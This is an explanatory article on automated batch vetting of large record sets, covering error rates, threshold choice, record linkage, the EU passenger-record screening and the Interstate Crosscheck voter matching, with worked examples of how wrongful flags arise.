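# Automated vetting of millions of records: errors, human review and audit

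## What batch vetting is and how a run works

Batch vetting means running one automated check over a large set of existing records to decide who needs further scrutiny or action. The set may be a voter roll, a list of benefit claimants or the files of everyone who holds a certain visa. Each pass over the whole set is called a run. During a run, the system flags the records it identifies as needing scrutiny or action. Some organisations repeat the check on the same people, on a schedule or whenever new data arrive, which is called continuous vetting.

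Benefit agencies use batch vetting to find payments to people who no longer qualify, as the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), did when it had Child Benefit claims compared with travel records. Election officials use it to find registered voters who have died or are not citizens. Hanna's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026) reports that at least 67 million US voter registrations have gone through one federal check. Immigration authorities use it on people who already hold visas, about 55 million of them in the American case. *Continuous Vetting*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs federal background checks, describes automated checks of US security clearance holders against criminal, terrorism and financial databases. UK public bodies have compared payroll, benefit and other records since 1996 through the National Fraud Initiative, and the Cabinet Office's *Code of Data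 Matching Practice* (2017) gives its history and rules. Companies rescreen their business partners when a government changes its list of parties they may not deal with, a task covered in Thomson Reuters' software manual *Batch Screening Management*. Employers also screen stored pools of job applications in one pass, though this is a borderline case because the people in the pool applied for something.

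### How it differs from checking one applicant

In the more familiar kind of check, an official compares an application for a benefit or licence with other records before approving it. Audit Scotland's *Draft Code of data matching practice 2026* (2026) calls this "point of application matching", and uses "batch matching" for the comparison of a large number of records from several data sets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy*, written for the US Congress in 1986, already had separate chapters on computer matching and on "front-end verification" of applicants. US law uses one term for both, since the definition of a "matching program" in the *Privacy Act of 1974* covers establishing a person's eligibility as well as checking "continuing compliance".

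For the person concerned, a batch run is very different from a check on an application. An applicant expects questions and probably has the papers to hand. In a batch run nobody has applied for anything. The people in the file may have settled their affairs with the agency ten years ago, and most of them do not know that a check is under way. Audit Scotland points out that the National Fraud Initiative does not need their consent. The initiative has to process honest people's data to find the dishonest claims. Participating bodies inform people through privacy notices, which they should ideally reissue before each round. These notices say only that an agency may match people's data at some point, not whether a run has taken place or what the result was. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1986 that individuals could rarely learn of misuse of their records, and many people still first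 learn of a run from a letter or a payment that fails to arrive.

Faults also spread differently. An official who misreads a rule on Monday gets it wrong for the people she sees on Monday, and an angry applicant or a colleague may put her right by Wednesday. A fault in a batch check reaches everyone it fits on the same day, before anybody has had a chance to complain. (The reverse is also true, and it is a real advantage: the check treats identical records identically, and one repair mends it for everybody.)

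Agencies do not always accept the label "batch". SAVE, the US government's service for verifying citizenship and immigration status, now lets other agencies upload a file with a list of cases instead of typing them in one by one. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) states that "this is not batch processing but SAVE creating each case individually". That may accurately describe the software, but when the file lists people already in an agency's records, the upload is batch vetting by the definition above, because the same check runs on every person and none of them asked for it. SAVE had processed over 205 million queries as of October 2025, compared with 25 million in all of 2024, according to official figures in Business Today's *USCIS upgrades voter verification system to prevent non citizens from voting* (2025). List uploads are unlikely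 to explain the whole increase, since the department also stopped charging state and local agencies for using the service.

### Why agencies do it

The reason agencies give most readily for batch vetting is that people do not report changes, and Child Benefit supports their case. HMRC pays the benefit to around 6.9 million families, and a family can claim for a newborn and then have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated it overpaid £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit. Most of that went to claimants who had not told HMRC about a change, such as a teenager leaving education or a move abroad.

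Agencies also say that their existing checks miss these cases. To find claimants who had emigrated, HMRC had relied on limited data, including cases where the claimant had told another part of HMRC about leaving. Such a method will not find people who told nobody. Security clearances had a similar gap. The U.S. Coast Guard, which is moving its staff to continuous vetting, says the traditional reinvestigation took place every five to ten years. An official quoted by the U.S. Department of War in 2021 claimed that problems that might once have taken years to discover are now found in close to real time.

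An agency could instead ask everyone to reconfirm their eligibility. HMRC expected its travel-data check to place a small administrative burden on eligible claimants caught up in it, and thought this was better than making all claimants prove their eligibility periodically. This is a good argument, because reconfirmation would make several million families fill in forms to catch a small minority, and it also stops some payments wrongly. Payments for 16- to 19-year-olds already end automatically unless the parent confirms that the child is staying in education, so a parent who overlooks the letter can lose money the family is entitled to. But the burden of a wrong flag may not be small for the household affected, which gets no warning, whereas reconfirmation is a light task that everyone expects. The batch check is the better option only if wrong flags are few and easy to clear, and an agency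 has to measure both.

Under the Cabinet Office code, the National Fraud Initiative may match data sets only if there is reasonable evidence that fraud is occurring and that the match is likely to detect it. New kinds of matching start as pilots, which can be extended nationally only if they identify a "significant" level of potential fraud. This standard is fairly loose, since either a few serious cases or a larger number of minor ones can meet it.

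### One record through a run

Suppose a regional government pays a heating allowance to 400,000 people. People qualify only if their earnings average £1,500 a month or less over the year. Ruth Hallam, a school cook, earns £1,100 a month. In May her employer also pays her £600 in arrears from a late pay deal, so she receives £1,700 that month. In June the government runs a check on every recipient.

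The run begins when staff copy certain fields from the live system (name, date of birth, address, National Insurance number) into a file, called an extract, that is correct as of one date. The details of the request matter. For example, HMRC noticed only after its first large rollout had begun that the travel matches it received covered five years, while those in its pilot had covered 12 months.

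Next, staff clean the file. They put dates into one format, drop closed claims and remove duplicates, so that "HALLAM R" and "Ruth Hallam" do not count as two people. Audit Scotland also expects bodies to correct errors found in earlier exercises before they send their data again.

The next step is record linkage, which means deciding whether entries in two databases belong to the same person. Ruth's allowance record and her entry in the payroll database both include a National Insurance number, so they are easy to link. Without a shared number, the system has to use details like names, birth dates and addresses. Some of these details change, and strangers sometimes share them.

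The system then applies the check. Because the payroll data arrive monthly, it compares only the latest month's pay with £1,500. Ruth's £1,700 is above that, so the system flags her. It doesn't flag most of the 400,000 people, and they will probably never hear of the check. But suppose that 900 other school staff under the same pay deal also draw the allowance, and that the arrears pushed all of them over £1,500 in May. The run flags all 900 in the same afternoon, although they are all still entitled to the allowance.

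When a reviewer opens Ruth's case and the screen shows April's pay next to May's, the arrears are obvious and the reviewer rejects the flag. The share of flags that reviewers reject is called the override rate. The flag probably stands if the screen shows only May, or if the reviewer has two minutes per case. Audit Scotland insists that a match is not necessarily evidence of fraud, and that nobody should make a decision on one until an investigator has considered the circumstances.

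If the flag stands, the agency may write to Ruth and ask for payslips, or it may stop the allowance first and ask for them afterwards. A step against a flagged person, such as suspending a payment or cancelling a registration, is called an adverse action.

The last step is correction. Ruth needs her allowance back, and the check needs to be fixed or it will flag her again when she next receives a lump sum. For bad data, the National Fraud Initiative has a procedure in which bodies report substantial errors they have corrected, so that the same errors do not generate new matches. The Cabinet Office also keeps reference codes for past matches, along with the investigators' comments, so that people are not needlessly investigated again.

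### Four kinds of check

The run that checked Ruth used a fixed rule. Other runs use an exact match against a list, a statistical score, or a language model that reads text, and many systems combine several of these. The type of check matters to anyone who reviews or contests a flag, because each type produces a different sort of explanation.

An exact match compares a person's identifiers with entries on a list, such as a register of deaths. When an agency submits a Social Security number to SAVE, the Social Security Administration returns a separate "true" or "false" for the number, the name and the date of birth, along with a letter for citizenship ("A" is a US citizen) and a yes or no for death. A reviewer can see which field failed, but not whether the list is up to date or why the field failed, for example whether a name didn't match because the person changed it after marrying or because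 they are an impostor.

With a fixed rule, the system can name the rule and the values that triggered it, such as pay of £1,700 against a limit of £1,500, or an absence from the UK of 12 weeks or longer. The person can dispute those figures. The output doesn't show whether the rule tests the right thing, and Ruth was flagged because the system correctly applied a bad rule.

A model fitted to past cases gives each record a statistical score, and the system flags records that score above a threshold. If the model simply adds up a weight for each feature, anyone can list what raised a given score. For a more complex model, such a list is an approximation. Either way, the explanation is that the record resembles earlier cases that turned out badly, and it is hard to know what evidence would refute that. According to the Cabinet Office code, the governing UK Act bars officials from using the data-matching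 powers to identify characteristics or behaviour that suggest nothing more than a person's potential to commit fraud in future. Statistical methods seem to be allowed, since Audit Scotland describes the Cabinet Office as applying "predictive analysis techniques" alongside matching rules to look for anomalies. The law appears to let officials look for inconsistencies in current records but not guess what someone might do later.

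A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can work on material that the other kinds of check handle poorly, such as case notes, letters, CVs and social media posts. It returns a label and, if asked, a reason in fluent prose. That reason is also generated text, and it may not reflect what produced the label. The model can also quote the passage in question, which a reviewer can then look up. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of check an agency is using. Defense One (2026) reported that AI is coming into US background checks, but the remarks it covered did not specify which systems.

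### Counting right and wrong flags

The same small table describes how well any kind of check did. Suppose a run covers 1,000 people's records, and 20 of those people have the condition being checked for, which here means that they are no longer entitled to a payment, whether or not they meant to deceive anyone.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
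| Does not have it | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all records that truly have the condition: 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
- The false positive rate is the share of records without the condition that the check flags anyway: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of records with the condition that the check flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
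- Precision is the share of flagged records that truly have the condition: 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, sometimes to an agency's advantage. An official can truthfully announce that the check wrongly flags only 5% of entitled people, even though a caseworker who goes through the 65 flags will find that three out of four are wrong. Both figures count the same 49 people, first as a share of the 980 who are entitled and then as a share of the 65 flags.

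The agency does not see this whole table either. Careful review of the flagged records identifies the 16 correct flags and the 49 false ones, which gives the precision. The 4 missed cases are among the 935 records that nobody opened, so recall and the false positive rate stay unknown until somebody checks a sample of those as well.

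## Estimating wrongful flags before the run

Before a run, an agency can fill in the same table with estimates instead of counts. To do this, it needs the number of records, the prevalence, the recall and the false positive rate.

Suppose an agency plans to check 10 million people's records for a condition that one person in 2,000 has. The check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. So 5,000 people have the condition, and the check flags 4,750 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,995,000 people, or 49,975. Precision is 4,750 out of 54,725, or 8.7%, so reviewers will see ten or eleven wrong flags for every right one.

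Bayes' rule, the theorem for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer without counting people. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The numerator is the share of all records that the check flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. In the example, the fraction is 0.000475 / (0.000475 + 0.0049975), or 0.087.

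The result surprises people because a check that wrongly flags one person in 200 sounds accurate. It does give the right answer for 99.5% of the records, but a check that flagged nobody would be right for 99.95% of them. People commit the base rate fallacy when they judge a flag by the accuracy of the check and forget how rare the condition is.

The forecast changes a great deal with the inputs. All four rows below assume 10 million records and a recall of 95%.

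| Prevalence | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 | 49,975 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | 4,750 | 4,998 | 49% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 475 | 49,998 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 47,500 | 49,750 | 49% |

Better recall would raise precision only slightly, to 9.1% even if the check caught all 5,000 people in the first row. As a rule of thumb, most flags on a rare condition will be wrong unless the false positive rate is below the prevalence.

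If a condition is rare, the number of wrong flags hardly changes when only the prevalence changes. An agency can therefore forecast how many people it will wrongly flag without knowing exactly how rare the condition is, but it cannot forecast how many it will correctly flag.

### Where the three numbers come from

An agency can estimate recall and the false positive rate by testing the check on records whose true status is already known, such as closed investigations. The recall estimate will probably be too high, because the known cases are the ones earlier methods found, and the check may do worse on people those methods missed. For the false positive rate, the agency needs to test ordinary records, with their usual typing errors and gaps, because small differences matter at this scale. If the true rate is 0.6% rather than 0.5%, the agency will wrongly flag another 9,995 people.

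A dry run gives a firmer figure without anyone reviewing a case. The agency runs the check over the whole file, takes no action and counts the flags. Suppose there are 54,725 flags. If no more than 5,000 people can have the condition, at least 49,725 of the flags must be wrong. Even if the agency knows only that the condition affects at most one person in 1,000, or 10,000 people in this file, at least 44,725 flags are wrong.

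Agencies should be wary of a supplier's precision figure. Suppliers may test on a set in which half the records have the condition, where the check in the example would have a precision of 99.5%. The check's recall and false positive rate can carry over to the live file if the people in the test set are similar to those in the file, but its precision can't, because precision depends on prevalence.

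Prevalence is usually the least known of the three, because people hide the condition or don't know that they have it. Counts of past cases leave out everyone who was never caught. Estimates of financial loss don't measure prevalence. HMRC's 2.0% for Child Benefit, for example, is a share of spending, not the share of families who have moved abroad. A random sample is the best method in principle, but rare conditions need very large samples. If one person in 2,000 has the condition, a sample of 2,000 records will contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. People also tend to propose a check because they think the problem is common.

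The sensible course is to calculate the forecast at the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and check whether the run would still be worth doing at the lowest. A pilot can narrow the range. If investigators check every flag from a pilot on 100,000 records and confirm 48, and recall is about 95%, roughly 50 people in the pilot had the condition, or one in 2,000. The pilot's error rates will be a poor guide unless it uses the same kind of data as the full run, which HMRC's travel-data pilot did not.

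### Choosing a threshold

Many checks produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the system flags a record. Suppose the figures in the main example come from a loose threshold, and a strict threshold on the same check has a recall of only 70% but a false positive rate of 0.05%. The strict threshold would correctly flag 3,500 records and wrongly flag 4,998.

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 1,250 more cases and wrongly flags about 45,000 more people, or 36 people for each extra case. The loose threshold is worth using only if missing a case does more than 36 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. Precision at the loose threshold is 8.7% overall but only 2.7% among the extra flags, so the overall figure makes the change look better than it is.

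Suppose a missed case costs the public £3,000 in payments to someone who is not entitled to them. Suppose also that the agency suspends payment as soon as it flags a record, and that each wrongful suspension costs £400, counting staff time and the household's missed rent or borrowing. The loose threshold then saves an extra £3.75 million but causes about £18 million of extra damage, so the agency should choose the strict one.

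Suppose instead that a flag only prompts a clerk to look at other information already on the system, as the reviewer did with Ruth Hallam's April pay. Nobody writes to the claimant, and the payment continues. If each check costs £4, checking the 46,000 or so extra flags costs about £185,000, against the same £3.75 million. The loose threshold is now clearly better, even though about 97% of the extra flags are wrong, because the checks are cheap and do no harm to the person flagged.

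The general rule is to flag a record when the chance that it has the condition is greater than W / (W + M), where W is the loss from a wrongful flag and M is the loss from a missed case. This threshold is about 12% with immediate suspension and about 0.13% with the clerk. It depends on what happens after a flag, so an agency that changes the follow-up has to set the threshold again.

The clerk will sometimes be wrong too. If she wrongly stops payment to 2% of the 45,000, then 900 households lose £400 each, and the loose threshold is still clearly better. She would have to be wrong about one household in five before the gain disappeared. By this arithmetic the agency could cut off almost 9,000 entitled households and break even, which many people would find intolerable. Some harms have no obvious monetary value, such as losing one's vote because a check wrongly cancelled one's registration.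 For these it is more honest to state the ratio directly, such as how many eligible voters an official may wrongly remove in order to remove one who is ineligible.

Staff numbers also limit the choice of threshold. If the office can properly examine only 10,000 flags, it can handle the strict threshold's 8,500 or so but not the loose threshold's 54,725, even if the cost comparison favours the loose one. If it chooses the loose threshold anyway, reviewers will end up skimming, and the follow-up will no longer be harmless.

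Whoever sets the threshold also decides, often without noticing, how many wrongful flags are acceptable to avoid one missed case. An engineer at a contractor who picks the loose threshold because it finds more cases has in effect decided that one missed case is worse than 36 wrongful flags. Engineers should work out what each threshold would do. Choosing among them is a judgement about public money and people's rights, so someone accountable for both, such as a minister or the head of the agency, should choose in writing before the run. Legislators could set the acceptable number themselves, but they tend to leave it vague, as the EU did with air passengers.

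### The EU's air passenger check

Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send their booking records to a police or border unit in each member state. The unit checks every passenger against databases of wanted people and against set criteria, such as an oddly long and expensive route. A staff member must review each match before the unit passes it to the police or customs. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that the criteria are supposed to keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified to a minimum; the directive does not quantify that minimum.

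A Belgian human rights group challenged the system before the EU's Court of Justice. In its *Ligue des droits humains* judgment (C-817/19), the CJEU (2022) called the number of incorrect matches "fairly substantial". Individual review had rejected at least five in six of the people the automated check identified in 2018 and 2019.

The figures come from a European Commission staff document (2020). In 2018 the automated check picked out 0.25% of passengers and reviewers confirmed 0.04%, so they rejected 84% of the matches. In 2019 the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%, so they rejected 81%. The Court's "at least" five out of six (83%) is therefore slightly too high for 2019.

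The remaining 16% to 19% are people whom a reviewer thought worth passing on, not all of whom are criminals. Wernick and colleagues note that the Court never defined a true match. The share of flagged people who are offenders is probably lower, but nobody can calculate it from these figures.

The 2019 figures give a false positive rate of at least 0.48%, close to the 0.5% in the main example. Critics of the system, whose forecast Wernick and colleagues repeat, had predicted 500,000 false positives a year if the system was 99.9% accurate. The real error rate was nearly five times what they assumed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2021), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied the 2019 shares to 924 million air passengers and estimated about 5.45 million matches a year, of which reviewers would reject 4.4 million and pass on 1.0 million. This estimate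 is rough because it combines 2019 shares with 2018 traffic and may include some flights for which nobody collected the data. The board blamed false matches partly on booking records without birth dates, which make it hard to tell two people apart.

The European Commission had used the same percentages to argue that the system delivers "targeted results" and leaves the vast majority of travellers alone. That is also true, but a tiny share of a very large population is still millions of people, so readers need both the percentage and the number of people.

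The value of the matches depends on what they lead to. The European Commission described the arrest of a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin, whose booking fitted criteria drawn from earlier smugglers. In another case, police met a man wanted for kidnapping and attempted murder as he came off a flight from Asia. The EDPB was unconvinced by the 13 case studies. It objected that the Commission had not released the details and that an ordinary border check would have caught at least one of the fugitives anyway. The point about border checks is fair, because the benefit of a check is only what it adds to those already in place. However, it does not apply to the heroin case, where the police had no earlier record of the passenger to find.

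The CJEU accepted that the false positives limit the system's suitability for fighting serious crime, but did not think they made it unsuitable. It said that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly. The argument for the loose threshold with the clerk was similar: a poor first filter is tolerable when a careful second one follows. But the second filter can do more harm here, since an officer may go through a traveller's details in police files. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog observed that the judges did not clarify when a system produces too many false positives to be proportionate.

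The judgment narrowed the system. Member states may now check all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise, they must pick routes where there is a specific reason to look. Checking fewer people produces fewer wrong flags, and if the chosen routes do carry more offenders, prevalence is higher and so is precision. The Court also generally ruled out systems that change their own criteria by learning from data.

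Governments have been slow to follow. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the board was still urging member states to amend their laws as soon as possible, according to IDPC's *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The board advises keeping passenger data for no more than an initial six months, Agence Europe's *‘PNR’ directive* reports, whereas the directive had allowed five years for everybody. EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) is still the current guidance, and a new version in July 2026 changed only a footnote. In Germany, a court in Wiesbaden found the federal police's passenger screening unlawful, according to heise online's *Council agrees*. The same article reports that new EU rules will have airlines send advance passenger information, the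 identity details they collect at check-in, through a central router. More reliable identity details might reduce false matches, but outsiders will struggle to tell because member states do not have to report their false positive rates.

### How many false alarms the public accepts

If neither the legislature nor the courts will specify a number, one could ask the people who are screened. Wernick and colleagues did this in April 2023 by surveying 1,550 adults in Finland, chosen from a market research company's internet panel to match the population by gender, age and region. They randomly assigned 772 to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about ferries.

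Each respondent read about a screening of 200 passengers. A computer flagged some of them, and police officers then reviewed the flagged passengers' personal information to sort them into criminals and false alarms. The number of false alarms varied at random from 1 to 30, and the number of criminals from 0 to 4. The respondent had to choose between catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts.

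The researchers turned each answer into a range. Someone who chose security when shown ten false alarms would presumably accept more than ten, and someone who chose privacy would want fewer. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these ranges to estimate the acceptable number. It was 25.8 out of 200 (12.9%) for air travel, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.2 to 28.5, and 22.1 (11.1%) for ferries. The paper's headline figures of 14.7% for air and 9.7% for sea are the highest and lowest subgroup estimates, for women asked about flying and men asked about ferries.

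These rates are very high. The air travel rate is about 27 times the share of passengers whom the EU system wrongly flagged in 2019. Wernick and colleagues calculate that a rate of this size would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU, and they doubt that the system could handle that many.

There are several reasons not to use 12.9% as a target. No respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimates sit near the top of the range shown, where they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The survey also worded the choice as a general preference for security or privacy, and some respondents may have given little thought to the number they saw. Finns trust their police more than most people do, and only 2% of the sample said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The researchers also suspect that people discount a harm they expect to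 happen to someone else.

The result is hard to use as an exchange rate between false alarms and criminals caught, because the number of criminals caught made no detectable difference to the answers. People who read that the screening had caught nobody were about as tolerant as people who read that it had caught four. The range may have been too narrow to show an effect.

The scenario also assumed that the officers always recognise an innocent passenger, and it left out the criminals whom the computer misses. Respondents were therefore judging something close to the clerk's second look, where a wrongly flagged person loses only some privacy. Their tolerance is evidence about checks of that kind, so it does not support an agency that stops people's payments before reviewing the flags.

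## Matching people across databases

The forecasts so far have taken the false positive rate as given. In a check that compares two databases, many wrong flags come from errors in record linkage. Ruth Hallam's records were easy to link because both contained her National Insurance number. Suppose instead that the payroll file held only names, birth dates and postcodes, and that the government had to find its 400,000 recipients among 2 million workers.

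### From two files to a list of pairs

The first step is to put the records in a consistent format. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two files that list the same four people. Looking for exact matches on first and last names links only one of them, because the files differ in a hyphen, a nickname and the spelling of a surname (Steele or Steel). Software can convert names to the same case, remove punctuation and titles, recognise that Ash may be Ashley, and check whether someone has swapped the day and month in a date.

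Cleaning should also catch invented birth dates, since clerks who don't know the real date sometimes enter the first of the month. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that 14% of records of people who voted in the 2012 US presidential election had a birthday on the first of a month, when the true share should be about 3%. Two strangers with the same placeholder seem to share a birth date, so the paper leaves these records out of its main analysis.

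Next, the system has to limit which pairs it compares, since 400,000 recipients and 2 million workers make 800 billion possible pairs. It uses blocking, which means comparing only records that agree on something, such as region or birth year. If birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, blocking on birth year leaves about 13 billion pairs. But if one of a person's two records has a typing error in the birth year, the system never compares them, so a second pass that blocks on a different field may be worthwhile.

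Blocking is as old as automated linkage. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues matched Canadian birth and marriage records, comparing only those whose surnames sounded alike under a phonetic code. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, report that the method processed ten records a minute and found about 98.3% of the true matches, and that only 0.7% of its links were wrong. Sayers and colleagues warn that common phonetic codes were designed for anglicised names, so results that good may not carry over to a more varied population.

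### Scoring a pair

The simplest way to match records is to link two of them only if all the chosen fields agree. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, rules like this rarely link records from different people but often miss true matches, because one recording error is enough to prevent a match.

Whether a missed match does harm depends on what triggers the flag. A strict matching rule protects living people when an agency flags those it finds in a register of deaths, but it can cause people to be flagged wrongly when the agency flags those it fails to find in a database. Georgia used to require an exact match between a voter's registration and the records of the state driver agency or the Social Security Administration. Binette and Steorts note that a typing error or a variant spelling could put a registration on hold.

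The alternative is to score how well two records agree. Most scoring follows a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It needs two numbers for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when they belong to different people.

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Birth dates have a high m because they never change, but it falls short of 1 because people mistype them or enter a placeholder when they don't know the date. Sex is a poor identifier because its u is about 50%. The two numbers give each field a weight:

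agreement weight = log2(m / u)

disagreement weight = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

The system adds the weights for all the fields. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. The figures below are illustrative; the surname's u and the birth date's m are example values from Splink.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
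|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 | −3.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00005 | +14.26 | −5.64 |
| Postcode district | 0.80 | 0.01 | +6.32 | −2.31 |

Suppose Ruth's allowance record and a payroll entry agree on both names and the date of birth, but the payroll entry has a different postcode district. The pair scores 7.57 + 6.49 + 14.26 − 2.31, or 26.01. The odds that the two records belong to the same person are therefore about 68 million times higher than before the fields were compared.

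But the odds of a match were very poor to begin with. If 300,000 of the recipients have a payroll entry, then 300,000 of the 800 billion possible pairs are correct matches, or about one in 2.7 million. That is a weight of −21.35. Adding it to 26.01 gives 4.66, which means odds of about 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

If the second file is instead a register of 2 million emigrants, and only 300 of the recipients are really in it, the starting weight falls to −31.31 and the total to −5.30. The probability that the two records belong to the same person is then about 2.5%, even though they agree exactly as well as before. The base rate fallacy applies to linkage too, and agencies are especially exposed to it because few of their own people usually belong on the lists they check against.

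A good system makes finer distinctions than the table does. It can give Steele and Steel a weight between full agreement and disagreement, since five of the six letters match. It can also give more weight to a match on a rare surname than to a match on Smith, which many strangers share.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the records belong to one person, but often they aren't. Two records with the same postcode will nearly always have the same town, so adding both weights counts the same evidence twice. Even names and birthdays are related. Goel and colleagues found that voters called June were more likely than others to have been born in June, and those called Josefina on 19 March, the name day for Josefina.

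The last step is to set two cut-offs. The system links pairs scoring above the upper one and rejects pairs scoring below the lower one, and a person reviews those in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for chosen rates of false links and missed links, this procedure sends the fewest pairs to a person. In practice the real error rates often differ from the chosen ones, and Binette and Steorts quote an account of staff on the 1990 US census setting cut-offs by "eyeballing" lists of pairs. Linkage software routinely includes the middle category. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, for example, lists match, non-match and unsure as the possible results. Agencies that run checks on voters or claimants often drop this middle category and classify everyone as either a match or a non-match.

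### Strangers who share a name and birthday

Many public databases identify people only by name and date of birth. Pairs of people who share both are common in a large file, but a match can seem like enough to identify someone because few people have ever met anyone with their own name and birthday.

Among 1,000 people with the same first and last name, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, about 23 pairs would share a birth date by coincidence. Any two of these people have only a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a date, but 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs. With 2,000 people, there would be about 91 coincidental matches, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Names also go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be born in the same years, which produces more matches than an even spread would.

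Lists of people alleged to have voted illegally in New Jersey relied on matching names and birth dates. In a statement from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, the political scientist Michael McDonald objected that treating two people with the same name and birth date as one person ignored basic statistics. He and Justin Levitt, a lawyer at the center, later estimated how much of the apparent double voting was coincidence. According to Goel and colleagues, McDonald and Levitt found 884 pairs of votes in New Jersey's 2004 election with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They then simulated the election to see how many pairs would match by chance, drawing each voter's birth year from the real age distribution and each birthday at random within the year. They concluded that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice, so roughly half of the pairs probably came from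 different people.

Their estimate was probably still too high. They drew birth years without regard to the voter's name, which ignores fashions in names, and they spread birthdays evenly over the year. Goel and colleagues corrected both in a study of the whole country. They sorted votes into groups with the same first name, last name and birth year, and estimated the number of double voters in each group as

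(M − P × c) / (1 − c)

where M is the number of pairs with the same birthday, P is the number of possible pairs and c is the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday. In a group of 200 votes, for example, there are 19,900 possible pairs and c is about 1 in 365, so about 54.5 pairs should match by chance. If 56 do, the estimate is 1.5 double voters. The formula can't say which of the 56 pairs they are. It is good for measuring a problem and useless for drawing up a list of culprits.

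After dropping unreliable records, the researchers had about 104 million votes and 763,133 pairs of votes that matched on name and birth date. They estimated that 21,724 of these pairs were double votes, or one in 35. McDonald and Levitt's method produced an estimate of about 200,000 double votes on the same data. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the new estimate is about one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

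### The Interstate Crosscheck programme

In the Interstate Crosscheck programme, a group of states pooled their voter rolls. Each state received a list of its registrations that matched one in another state on first name, last name and date of birth, and some states acted on these matches. In 2012 the programme processed over 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million. It later publicised a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters".

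Goel and colleagues obtained the list sent to Iowa in 2012, which contained 100,140 pairs of registrations. The list also showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers matched. Among pairs of different people with the same name and birth date, only about one in 10,000 would match on those digits by chance. Both numbers were known for 34,900 pairs, and the digits matched in 25,987 of them. So about three-quarters of these pairs were one person registered twice, and the rest were two different people.

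Being registered twice is usually innocent, since people move and seldom cancel their old registration. The researchers linked the list to voting records and found that seven of the 25,987 people had a vote recorded in both states.

The programme recommended cancelling the older registration when the four digits matched and the middle names were consistent, and Indiana wrote much of this approach into law. But some voters still use the older registration. Someone may register in one state, move and register in another, then return to the first, which revives the original registration with its original date. In 2,542 of Iowa's pairs, the voter had used only the older registration. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each of the seven double votes prevented.

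That ratio depends on a very small number of double votes, and in the 2014 data it was lower, about 224 to one. Double voting may also have been unusually rare among the pairs with known digits. But even with ten times as many double votes, the policy would have impeded about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote stopped. In the policy's favour, around 90% of the cancellations would have removed a registration that nobody used to vote that year, and states do need to clear these out. The risk came from cancelling registrations based on the registration date alone, without first asking the voter.

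Matching is less accurate without the four digits, and about 65% of Iowa's pairs lacked them in at least one record. If Iowa had cancelled the older registration in all 34,900 pairs where it is known whether both records belong to the same person, it would have cancelled some people's registrations because they matched a stranger's. The same data suggest that this would have put around 5,700 legitimate votes at risk, or about 800 for each double vote.

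### The right person and the wrong information

These cases involve two kinds of error. The system can wrongly join the records of two different people, as it did with a quarter of the Iowa pairs. It can also match the right person to a record that is out of date or was never true.

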